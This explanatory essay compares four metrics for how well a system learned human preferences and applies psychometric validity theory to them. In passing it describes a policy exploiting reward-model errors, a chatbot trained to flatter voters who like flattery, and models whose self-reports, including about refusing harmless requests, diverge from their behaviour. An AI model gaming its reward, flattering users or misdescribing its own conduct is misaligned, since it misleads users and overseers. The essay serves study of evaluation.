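# Validating metrics for how well an AI system has learned human preferences

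## Four ways to score how well preferences were learned

In preference learning, a machine learning system estimates what people want from what they choose, rate or do. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down. The rules of chess define a win, but no formula defines a considerate reply to a worried patient or a comfortable drive through a busy city, so engineers collect human judgements and fit a model to them. The chatbots now in everyday use went through this kind of training.

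Researchers have four main ways to score how well a system has learned human preferences. Policy regret measures how much people lose when the system acts on what it learned. Distributional divergence compares the choices the system predicts with the choices people make. In a simulation, parameter error compares the preferences the system learned with the ones the simulation started from. Held-out preference accuracy ("accuracy" for short) measures how many human judgements the system gets right from a set held back for testing. A system that does well on one of these does not necessarily do well on the others, as an example with one question and three possible answers shows.

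### Learning a reward from behaviour and from comparisons

All four scores assume that each possible outcome has a true reward, a number for how good the outcome is for the people concerned. Nobody can observe this number directly, so only an experimenter who has written it into a simulation knows it. The system estimates the true reward from human evidence, and this estimate is the learned reward.

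The older kind of evidence is behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a system to act so as to collect reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's actions and infers a reward that would explain them. Usually, several rewards would explain the same actions. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) gives a small example in which at least three reasonable rewards explain the same behaviour, and proposes computing a probability for every candidate instead of choosing one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds more practical problems. The method needs good demonstrations, a system trained this way struggles to outdo its demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

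Comparisons avoid much of this. A person looks at two answers, or two recordings of a robot, and picks the better one, which takes far less skill than writing the ideal answer or steering the robot.

Either way, the learner needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(b)), where the sum runs over all the options b.

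Here r is the true reward and β is a "rationality" coefficient. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best option. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use this one model for demonstrations, for comparisons and even for the moment at which someone presses a robot's emergency stop. In a demonstration the exponent contains the long-run value of an action rather than its immediate reward, but the form is the same. With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model:

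P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(a) − r(b)))).

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question with three possible answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and that β is 1. When offered all three, people choose A about 67 per cent of the time, B 24 per cent and C 9 per cent. When offered only A and B, they choose A 73 per cent of the time.

The formula contains only the difference between rewards, so comparisons can reveal only differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the three answers were worth 102, 101 and 100, people would choose exactly as before. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves each probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot show whether people have strong preferences or choose more consistently. Researchers therefore fix β, often at 1, and the scale of the learned rewards then reflects both the strength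 of preferences and the consistency of choices.

Engineers fit the learned reward, written r̂ below, by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training loss for each comparison is −ln P(preferred over rejected), computed from r̂. For language models, the learned reward is a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer the engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number for each question-answer pair.

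### From a learned reward to a policy

A reward model only grades actions or answers. Someone has to turn those grades into a policy, which is a rule the system uses to choose what to do or say.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the basic RLHF recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling its answers and having the reward model rate them. RLHF is now only part of this late stage of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, and they use RLHF mainly for style and for preferences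 that are hard to quantify.

An unrestrained optimiser would exploit whatever mistakes the reward model contains, so the usual objective includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. The policy maximises its average learned reward minus τ times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from that starting model, where the KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Liu and colleagues derive. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

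(probability under the starting model) × exp(r̂(answer)/τ).

This is the Boltzmann formula again, tilted towards what the model would have written anyway.

The fitting step makes r̂ good at predicting comparisons, but the next step uses r̂ to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to policies that are worse than the best available. Much of the disagreement among the four metrics arises because some evaluate the result of the first step and others the result of the second.

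### The four metrics, worked on three learners

Three learners have each estimated the values of answers A, B and C. Learner X estimates 20, 10 and 0, which puts the answers in the right order but makes every gap ten times too wide. Learner Y estimates 1.4, 1.5 and 0, which is close to the truth but puts B just above A. Learner Z estimates 2, 0 and 1, which is exactly right for A but reverses the order of B and C.

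**Policy regret** is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one:

regret = r(the answer that is best under r) − r(the answer that is best under r̂).

X and Z both pick A, so their regret is 0. Y picks B, which is worth 1 where 2 was available, so its regret is 1. Ghosal and colleagues rescale regret to make it comparable across tasks, with 0 for the best policy and 1 for a random one. Y's regret is still 1 on that scale, because a random pick among the three answers is also worth 1 on average. Y puts B ahead of A by only a tenth of a point, but that small error is enough to make its choice no better than the random average.

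This definition of regret assumes that the policy always picks the output with the highest score, but real policies often do not. For example, suppose we use best-of-n sampling from a language model that writes A, B and C equally often. With n = 2, selecting by Y or by Z loses about 0.22 of true reward compared with selecting by the true reward. With n = 8, Y loses 0.92 and Z loses only 0.04. Regret therefore depends on both the learned reward and how it is used.

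Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the quantity above the "best-response distance". They reserve "policy regret" for a different quantity from online learning, which compares the loss of someone still learning to act with the loss they would have had by following the best policy from the start.

**Distributional divergence** is the distance between the choice probabilities that the learned reward implies and those of the people it models. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the learned ones. The usual distance is again the KL divergence:

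divergence of q from p = Σ q(a)·ln(q(a)/p(a)).

X scores about 0.41, Y 0.13 and Z 0.15. X has the right favourite and the right order but scores worst because it implies that people almost always choose A, when they choose it two-thirds of the time.

The KL divergence is not symmetrical, and papers differ on which direction they use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the direction above because it penalises a learner for putting high probability on poor actions. It also penalises other errors, as X puts almost no probability on poor actions but has the largest penalty of the three. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025), which concerns models of how people and animals learn from reward, uses the other direction, Σ p(a)·ln(p(a)/q(a)), and describes it as an indirect metric for the underlying values. In this direction the three learners score 3.42, 0.12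 and 0.15. The order is unchanged, but X is now far behind because it gives almost no probability to choices that people make a third of the time.

Divergence and regret can be the same number. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines a policy's value as its true reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, and measures regret in that value. If the starting model writes A, B and C equally often and τ is 1, the exact form of the best policy makes this regret equal to the divergence of q from p, which is 0.41, 0.13 and 0.15. X has no regret on the plain definition but the most on this one, because its policy gets more true reward than the ideal penalised policy but strays further from the starting model than the true rewards can justify. "Regret" in an abstract can refer to either definition, so readers have to check which one the paper uses.

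**Parameter error** is the numerical distance between the learned reward, or the weights inside it, and the true one. With the Euclidean distance it is

error = √(Σ (r̂(a) − r(a))²),

which gives about 20.1 for X, 0.78 for Y and 1.41 for Z. Some papers leave out the square root or average the squares, and the order stays the same.

This metric is the most literal of the four and the most affected by the ambiguities described earlier. A learner with estimates of 102, 101 and 100 would predict every choice correctly and act perfectly, yet have an error of 173. Ghosal and colleagues found a milder case in their simulations. Learners that assumed people were noisier than they were had a larger parameter error than better-calibrated learners, but about the same regret. Their explanation was that shifting a reward by a constant changes the numbers but doesn't necessarily change the behaviour. Some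 researchers therefore use distances that ignore shifts and scale.

**Held-out preference accuracy** is the share of unseen comparisons in which the learned reward ranks the preferred answer higher. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give the standard definition, with ties counting half:

accuracy = (pairs with r̂(preferred) > r̂(rejected) + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

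The three answers form three pairs. Scored against the true order, X gets all three pairs right, Y gets A against B wrong, and Z gets B against C wrong. Actual human choices are noisy, so even the true reward would match only about 78 per cent of them here. Accuracy depends only on order, so X's tenfold exaggeration does not lower its score, and a mistake about the best answer counts as much as a mistake about the worst.

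One variant does treat those two mistakes differently. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark paper that tests 24 reward-model configurations, reports both pairwise accuracy and a stricter best-of-N accuracy. Each item has one preferred answer and three rejected ones, and under the best-of-N rule the reward model succeeds only if it ranks the preferred answer first. In this example, that rule gives X and Z full marks and Y zero, which matches the result from regret.

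| Learner | Learned rewards (A, B, C) | Regret | Divergence of learned from true | Parameter error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20, 10, 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 20.1 | 3/3 |
| Y | 1.4, 1.5, 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 2/3 |
| Z | 2, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.41 | 2/3 |

### What each metric requires

The true rewards are known in the example but not outside a simulation, and this strongly affects which metric researchers report.

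Parameter error can't be calculated without the true reward to compare against. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning with a chapter on preference data, advises against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute amount of utility. It recommends checking held-out accuracy, downstream behaviour and calibration (whether answers with a predicted 70 per cent chance of winning do win 70 per cent of the time).

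Computing regret requires both the true reward and a policy. The standard procedure, which Kaufmann and colleagues call the rollout method, is to train a policy on the learned reward, let it act, and add up what it earns under the true reward. This can be expensive, and in medicine or driving it can be dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids the rollout method because of its cost, even though it has access to the true reward. It instead scores how well the learned and true rewards agree in ranking whole courses of action, and argues that this is also the better test because it covers every course of action in the evaluation set, not just the top-ranked ones. That broader coverage matters little to someone who will only ever act on the top-ranked option, but a great deal to someone who doesn't yet know which options will be available.

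A policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to preferences. Razin and colleagues trained a language model to tell correct from incorrect answers to a hard puzzle, which was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They used an implicit reward model, in which the same model generates and scores answers, and an answer's reward is calculated from how much more probable training has made it. The model scored 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs correctly but did not generate a single correct route. A poor result from a trained policy may therefore reflect a bad reward or an inability to find the answers that a good reward would favour, and the regret figure does not distinguish between the two.

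When the true reward is unknown, researchers can use a substitute. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used two reward models as judges. It took 1,000 unused prompts, sampled eight answers to each from a language model, and had the reward model under test choose one for the judges to score. It then reported how much these choices improved on a baseline reward model's choices, relative to the baseline's own improvement over random choice. This measure is similar in form to regret, but no human does the scoring, so the result applies to people only to the extent that the judges' scores reflect human preferences.

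Computing the full divergence requires the true choice probabilities, which a simulation supplies but which otherwise have to be estimated by asking many people the same question. However, one direction of it can be partly recovered from ordinary choices using log-loss, the average over held-out choices of −ln of the probability that the learner gave to the option the person took. Over many choices, log-loss approaches the divergence of p from q plus a constant that depends only on the people. For choices among A, B and C, it would be about 4.25 for X, 0.96 for Y, 0.99 for Z and 0.83 for the true reward. A researcher with no access to the true reward could compute the first three figures but not the fourth, and so could rank the learners but not tell how much the best one could still improve.

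Accuracy has the fewest requirements of the four scores. It needs human comparisons that the learner has not seen, but no true reward, policy or choice probabilities. In a typical use, *DualEval* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models, checked two reward models against human votes that had a clear winner. The authors' own proprietary model picked the winner in 74 per cent of 195 coding comparisons and 88 per cent of 120 mathematics comparisons. A public model scored 57 per cent in coding, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and 71 per cent in mathematics. Accuracy became the everyday measure for reward models because it is convenient, which has no bearing on whether it measures the same thing as the other scores.

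### One attribute or several

X ranks first or ties for first on regret and accuracy, but ranks last on divergence and parameter error. Someone could make X look good or bad without saying anything false, by choosing which of these respectable metrics to report.

There are reasons to think the choice of measure matters little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues order their measures from weak to strong, starting with matching the best action, then matching the choice probabilities, and finally matching the rewards themselves. A learner that matches the rewards perfectly, with zero parameter error, also has zero divergence in its choice probabilities and zero regret from its actions. Ramachandran and Amir distinguished estimating a reward for its own sake, which they scored by the distance between rewards, from learning how to act, which they scored by lost value. They proved that both tasks have the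 same solution. The average of all candidate rewards, weighted by their probability given the evidence, minimises the expected squared error, and the best policy for this average minimises the expected loss from acting. In their experiments on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, their method beat an earlier algorithm on both losses. Ghosal and colleagues also found that regret and parameter error mostly moved together.

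These results hold for the best possible estimate, or for typical estimates from one family of methods. An evaluator usually has to compare two imperfect systems and decide which has learned better. In that case, the system that scores better on a stronger measure can still score worse on a weaker one. For example, Y is closer to the truth than Z on the most demanding measure but does worse on the least demanding one.

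Although Y and Z have the same accuracy, Z is better when A is available, because it gives people the best answer and Y does not. If A is unavailable, perhaps because the language model fails to write it or a filter blocks it, Y picks B and loses nothing. Z picks C and loses 1, which gives it a score of 2 on the rescaled measure, where a random choice scores 1. Z is then the worse learner, even though only the available answers have changed.

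Yet papers describe their results in much the same terms whichever metric they use. Ghosal and colleagues base their claim of "better reward learning" mainly on regret, while *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* calls agreement in ranking a strong measure of alignment. Do regret, divergence, parameter error and accuracy all measure the same attribute, some more crudely than others, or do they measure different attributes with the same name?

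## How psychometrics tests whether a score supports a claim

Psychologists have faced this question for generations because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they have no true value to check a test against. Two questionnaires with "anxiety" in the title may rank the same people differently, either because one is faulty or because they measure different things. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has methods for investigating which explanation is right. Its central concept is validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation or use of a score.

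### Constructs and criteria

A score can be used to support a claim about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is an observable outcome that someone wants the score to predict, as in the claim "This reward model will pick the winner in about three-quarters of new coding comparisons." The claim "This reward model has learned what programmers want" is about a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly, so researchers infer it from measurements.

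In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl explained why a claim that a test measures a construct, such as anxiety, needs more evidence than a claim that it predicts an outcome. Suppose that scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a psychologist tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in exact step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) To report that the test predicts sweating, the psychologist only has to describe the study. Other explanations matter if the psychologist says that the test measures proneness to anxiety. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl imagine further studies in which the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety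 scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results would make ambition an unlikely explanation.

Sometimes the criterion is also no better than the test it is used to check. In another of their examples, a psychologist wants to know whether counting the dots in a drawing task reveals "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. Human votes are a similar criterion in preference learning, because each vote is a small and fallible sample of what somebody wants.

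A measure can become more trusted than the criterion first used to validate it. People originally judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers then turned out to be more consistent than touch and to make physical laws simpler, and today nobody would correct a thermometer reading based on how warm something feels. A reward model could in principle become more trusted than individual votes in the same way, but this would require evidence beyond its agreement with votes.

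Without a perfect criterion, Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They call these laws a nomological network. In the small network for preference learning, true rewards produce choices through the Boltzmann formula, choices produce a learned reward, the learned reward selects a policy, and the policy produces outcomes that people like or dislike. Researchers can check this network only at the choices and the outcomes, and when a prediction fails, any link may be wrong. For example, the puzzle-solving model of Razin and colleagues could recognise correct routes but not produce them, so anyone who saw only its answers would think it was bad at recognising them.

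### Kinds of evidence

In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl distinguished four types of validation. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restated his 1989 theory, which treats all four as evidence for a single overall judgement and adds the consequences of using the test. Under this theory, validating a benchmark that scores reward models by their accuracy on a few thousand human comparisons would include examining the consequences of using the benchmark.

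Content evidence concerns whether the items represent the whole domain. If a benchmark contains only short factual questions, a high score is weak evidence about how well the system has learned preferences for medical advice or fiction. Messick calls this fault construct underrepresentation. The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores partly reflect something the test isn't meant to measure, as when difficult reading passages lower the science marks of poor readers. Similarly, if voters like long answers, a reward model can gain accuracy by favoring length. Whether that is a fault depends on the claim. Messick points out that reading skill contaminates a measure of scientific knowledge but is relevant to predicting success at a job that requires both. Favoring length likewise helps a reward model predict votes, but it contaminates a measure of how well the model judges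 quality.

Structural evidence concerns whether the scoring rule fits the structure of the attribute being measured. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. That may be fair for a general knowledge test, but ranking jokes well does not make up for a reward model ranking dangerous medical advice above safe advice. Pairwise accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, which suits only some purposes.

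Criterion-related evidence is predictive if reward models that do well on the benchmark later train better policies, and concurrent if benchmark scores match those from a more expensive test given at about the same time.

Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is low correlation with measures of different constructs. Cronbach and Meehl show how the two can put bounds on a test's validity. If creativity means something independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 0.40² = 16 per cent of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with an imperfect laboratory measure of creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60² = 36 per cent, which puts that share between 36 and 84 per cent. Cronbach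 and Meehl doubted that researchers could often get more precise than such bounds, or express construct validity in a single number.

Experiments can be more informative than correlations. When coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if their schoolwork also improves, and poor validity if it doesn't. A developer can run the same check by training a reward model on material that resembles the benchmark and seeing whether the policies it selects improve along with its benchmark score.

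Examining how a score arises can also help show whether it supports a claim. Many early studies defined empathy as a judge's ability to observe a person briefly and then predict their answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl cite a mathematical analysis that found these scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affected how they saw everybody, so a high score was not evidence that the judge could read a particular person's cues. Held-out preference accuracy has the same form as that empathy test, so a reward model can do well on it by reproducing what people generally pick, with little sensitivity to the particular person or request.

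Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people act on the scores. Under Messick's rule, harm from using a test counts against the validity of that use only when it comes from a fault in the measurement, such as a missing part of the construct or an irrelevant influence on scores.

### One name, several attributes

The jingle fallacy is the assumption that measures with the same name measure the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who study aggressiveness. One means open attacks on others, and the other also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness can persuade the first that it does not. "Regret" has the same problem in preference learning. In the worked example, learner X had no regret under one definition and the most of the three learners under the other.

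In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) used R. L. Thorndike's 1936 data from a social intelligence test and a mental alertness test. They arranged six parts of the tests so that each attribute had a memory task, a comprehension task and a vocabulary task. The three social intelligence tasks had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other and 0.33 with mental alertness tasks of a different type. Because the social intelligence tasks agreed less with each other than with tasks that supposedly measured something else, the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate attribute.

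Campbell and Fiske attribute such failures to the fact that every test combines a trait with a method. When supervisors rate teachers, for instance, a good general impression raises all the ratings. One early study found a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. A researcher with only one method cannot tell whether two scores correlate because the traits are related or because the method affects both scores. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, with all the correlations in one table.

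They reprint a small example of 166 people, with two traits (intelligence and effort) and two methods (peer ratings and objective measures).

| | Intelligence, rated | Effort, rated | Intelligence, objective | Effort, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, rated | (0.85) | | | |
| Effort, rated | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Intelligence, objective | **0.46** | 0.29 | n/a | |
| Effort, objective | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 | n/a |

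The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistently a method measures a trait when repeated under equivalent conditions. The original study reported none for the objective measures. The numbers in bold are validity values, which are for the same trait measured by different methods.

1. The validity values should be clearly above zero. At 0.46 and 0.40 they are, which is convergent evidence.
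2. Each validity value should be higher than the correlations in its row and column where both trait and method differ. Those are 0.46 and 0.29. Intelligence only ties with the higher one, and effort falls below it. Peers' ratings of intelligence match objective effort slightly better than their ratings of effort do.
3. Each validity value should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Both values beat the 0.10 between the objective measures and lose to the 0.66 between the ratings. Much of what the peers recorded was a general impression.
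4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Two traits give only one correlation per pair of methods, too few to form a pattern. Campbell and Fiske also analysed 22 traits in trainee clinical psychologists, whose teammates rated them and who rated themselves. The 231 correlations between traits in the teammates' ratings correlated 0.84 with the same 231 in the self-ratings, which is good evidence that the two methods reveal the same structure.

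Many of the matrices they collected failed the second or third check, and the method usually influenced scores more than the trait did. Reporting single validity figures had hidden this, because 0.46 looks respectable without the other 0.46 for comparison.

A matrix is also hard to interpret when its methods are too similar. In one example, verbal and pictorial questions tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts. An approximate analysis attributed 61 per cent of the systematic variation to a factor common to all four scores, about 21 per cent to the form of the questions and about 11 per cent to the subject. The common factor could be real technical competence or, since both forms were multiple choice, skill at multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske conclude that nobody can interpret it without more varied methods.

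### A matrix for preference learning

The same design could show whether different preference metrics measure one attribute. Recipes for training a reward model, for example 30 of them, would replace the people in the matrix. Researchers would run each recipe twice, once on human votes and once on choices simulated by a reference reward model, which stands in for human preferences so that the true reward is known. Measuring three candidate traits in both runs would give six scores per recipe.

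| Candidate trait | Method 1: simulated choices | Method 2: human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices | Accuracy on unseen simulated choices | Accuracy on unseen votes |
| Guiding action here | Regret when the reward model picks the best of n answers from the language model in use | How often a fresh panel prefers those picks to random answers |
| Guiding action elsewhere | The same regret with a different language model and new kinds of question | The same panel test under those new conditions |

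With regret reversed so that a higher score is always better, the six scores produce 15 correlations. Three are validity values, six compare different traits under the same method, and six compare different traits under different methods.

If all 15 correlations are high, the recipes that predict choices well also guide action well in both settings, and the score that is easier to obtain can often stand in for the harder ones. The candidate traits would then have failed the discriminant test. If accuracy instead correlates 0.7 with itself across methods but only 0.3 with guiding action in new settings, the two are separate abilities, and reporting one as evidence of the other is an example of the jingle fallacy. If correlations are high within each method but low between methods, the scores mostly reflect the particular judges and questions.

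That third pattern is a reason to be cautious about existing evidence. Ghosal and colleagues found that regret and parameter error mostly moved together, but both scores came from the same simulations. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two scores agree within a single method, and some of that agreement may come from the method.

Even a high correlation may not justify replacing one metric with another. Cronbach and Meehl allow a substitution only when neither test has appreciable reliable variation that the other doesn't share. Two metrics that correlate at 0.9 still have 19 per cent of their variation unshared. Some of this is noise, but the rest could determine which of two good reward models ranks higher. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations fall when the people tested differ little, so a study of only the best reward models could make two related metrics look unrelated.

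### Does validity belong to the test or to the claim?

The matrix shows which scores are correlated, but a researcher still has to decide which evidence a particular claim needs. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature gave far more guidance on how to collect evidence than on which evidence to collect. Kane proposes spelling out the steps from the score to the conclusion and gathering evidence for each. Messick describes how Kane applied this in 1992 to a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, identifying seven assumptions behind its use. A researcher can still miss a step this way. Messick objected that none of the seven assumptions covered the scoring rule, which let strength in some algebra skills offset weakness in others, and suggested that a separate minimum for each skill might place students better.

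To justify deploying a reward model by its accuracy on held-out votes, one would also need to show, roughly, that the votes reflect what people want, that the tested comparisons resemble the ones the policy will produce, that better ranking leads to better answers, and that the results are acceptable to the people they affect. Accuracy measures how well the model predicts the votes, but it isn't direct evidence for any of these claims.

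Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) separates the meaning of a score from its use. Evidence for an interpretation does not validate a use based on it. Rejecting a use, for example because of its negative consequences, does not necessarily undermine the interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick later argued similarly that validity is a property of what scores mean and the actions they support, not of the test itself.

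In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden rejected this whole approach. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On their view, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has evidence for it.

Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) develop the criticism in *Frankenstein's validity monster*. They think Messick and Kane merge three questions: whether a test measures the attribute, whether anyone has good evidence that it does, and whether using it is right. A good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to another. An intelligence test does not measure intelligence any better because society has benefited from it, and precise measurement cannot justify an unjust use. The claim that a thermometer measures temperature is scientific, whereas the claim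 that employers may hire by IQ depends on what people value. Borsboom and Wijsen concede that their definition is awkward for educational testing, where a test often measures a mixture of several kinds of knowledge and nobody can be sure that it is valid, but they do not think this is a reason to weaken the definition.

Messick was accused of mixing science with values, and he replied that the values were already present. Names such as "intelligence" or "competence" carry approval, and a validator who ignores this leaves it unexamined. The same is true of "alignment" and "better reward learning". Shepard (2016) also wants researchers to organise validation around particular uses, but considers Messick's table of validity a mistake. The table divided validity by evidence and consequences and by interpretation and use, which Shepard argues led to false dichotomies.

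In practice the two sides would often reach similar conclusions. Suppose voters enjoy flattery and a company trains a chatbot on a reward model that accurately predicts their votes. Borsboom and Wijsen would say that accuracy may still be a valid measure of vote prediction, and that whether the company should use it this way is a separate moral question. Kane could accept accuracy as a measure of vote prediction but reject this use of it. Messick would ask whether the harm arose because votes capture only part of what people want. None of them would treat high accuracy as proof that the chatbot is good for its users.

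The causal definition gives a definite test for metrics. Learner X exaggerated every gap between rewards tenfold and lost no accuracy, so accuracy is not a valid measure of how close learned rewards are to the true ones. Reversing two answers does change accuracy, so accuracy can be a valid measure of whether the order is right. Parameter error has the opposite weakness, since it also changes under shifts that leave every predicted choice unchanged. The definition also requires that the attribute exist, which is harder to meet. If "having learned human preferences" is a loose name for several abilities, no single attribute causes all four scores, and none of the scores can be a valid measure of it. Campbell and Fiske list this among the possible reasons why two measures fail to converge, along with the simpler one that a measure is bad.

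### Validity in AI evaluation

Jacobs and Wallach brought this vocabulary into machine learning with *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They pointed out that systems that score people for teaching effectiveness or risk of reoffending are measuring constructs, and that many disputes about their fairness are about whether the measurement matches the construct.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turned the ideas into a procedure for judging claims about AI systems. An evaluator decides whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct, whether it concerns the property that the test measured or a different one, and whether the inference relies on a construct as an intermediate step. Their example is a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Claiming that it can also solve textbook linear algebra problems requires only a modest further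 inference, but claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires a much larger one, and therefore much more evidence. They also think that earlier critics were too quick to discard imperfect benchmarks, because a score may support a narrow claim even if it cannot support a broad one. These judgments can have legal consequences, since Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

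Benchmark designers have often left this work undone. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks, and found recurring weaknesses in the definitions of what was being measured, the choice of tasks and the scoring. Psychology is an imperfect model. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists carry out the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

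Truong and Koyejo's Stanford textbook, *AI Measurement Science* (2026), draws on both sides of the dispute. It holds that an evaluation is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the responses, and it follows the broader tradition in gathering content, criterion, construct, external and consequential evidence. The broader evidence helps because the causal standard is hard to check. Different networks of causes can produce the same observed responses, so no dataset is enough by itself to establish validity. Similarly, in preference learning, several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

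### Constructs made for people

One objection to this approach is that psychologists designed their constructs for people. Extraversion describes a way in which people differ, but language models may not differ in that way. Researchers who gave models human personality questionnaires found that the answers did not reproduce the five broad traits found in people and changed with the order of the options. They also found that a model's answers can differ from its behaviour. These results could mean either that models' descriptions of themselves are uninformative or that the questionnaires ask about the wrong traits.

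In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) separated the two explanations by writing 300 questionnaire items about language model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Contreras then searched statistically for items that rose and fell together and found five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None closely matched a human personality trait. The items within each trait agreed strongly, and the traits reappeared when Contreras split the data in half.

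Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user prompts. Three language models rated all of them on the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Contreras also counted words, disclaimers and other features. The result resembles a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with self-report, human ratings and model ratings as the methods.

People and the judge models agreed moderately about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The 25 models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but models that described themselves as verbose wrote hardly more words than others.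 The correlations for four of the five traits stayed near zero after correction for inconsistency in the ratings. These traits were derived from the behaviour of models, so the use of human constructs cannot fully explain the gap between self-reports and ratings.

The study also found a risk in replacing human judges with models. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. The correlation with the judge models remained after controlling for length and formatting. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have concluded that it worked. The evidence for a difference between the two correlations is tentative, because it comes from one uncorrected test with p = 0.04, but the problem applies directly to preference studies in which one reward model scores another's choices.

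Another reply to the objection is that the procedures do not depend on human traits. Messick applies the term "score" to objects and institutions as well as people, and a check for convergence works the same way for reward models as for schoolchildren. Preference learning is also unusual because what the machine learns about, what people want, is a human attribute. Psychologists often assume that human intelligence is one general ability, and that assumption may not carry over to success at learning preferences.

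The objection is harder to answer for sampling. Psychologists can test thousands of people who grew up separately, but there are far fewer language models, and many share training data, methods or a developer. With 25 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the verbosity correlation of 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the questionnaire's verbosity trait changed considerably. Estimates from a matrix of 30 training recipes would be about as imprecise, and recipes that start from the same language model would provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

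## Proofs of what one good score implies about another

Correlations between metrics hold only for training recipes like those in the sample, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. If a small value of one metric guarantees a small value of another, researchers can measure whichever is easier. A single counterexample disproves such a guarantee.

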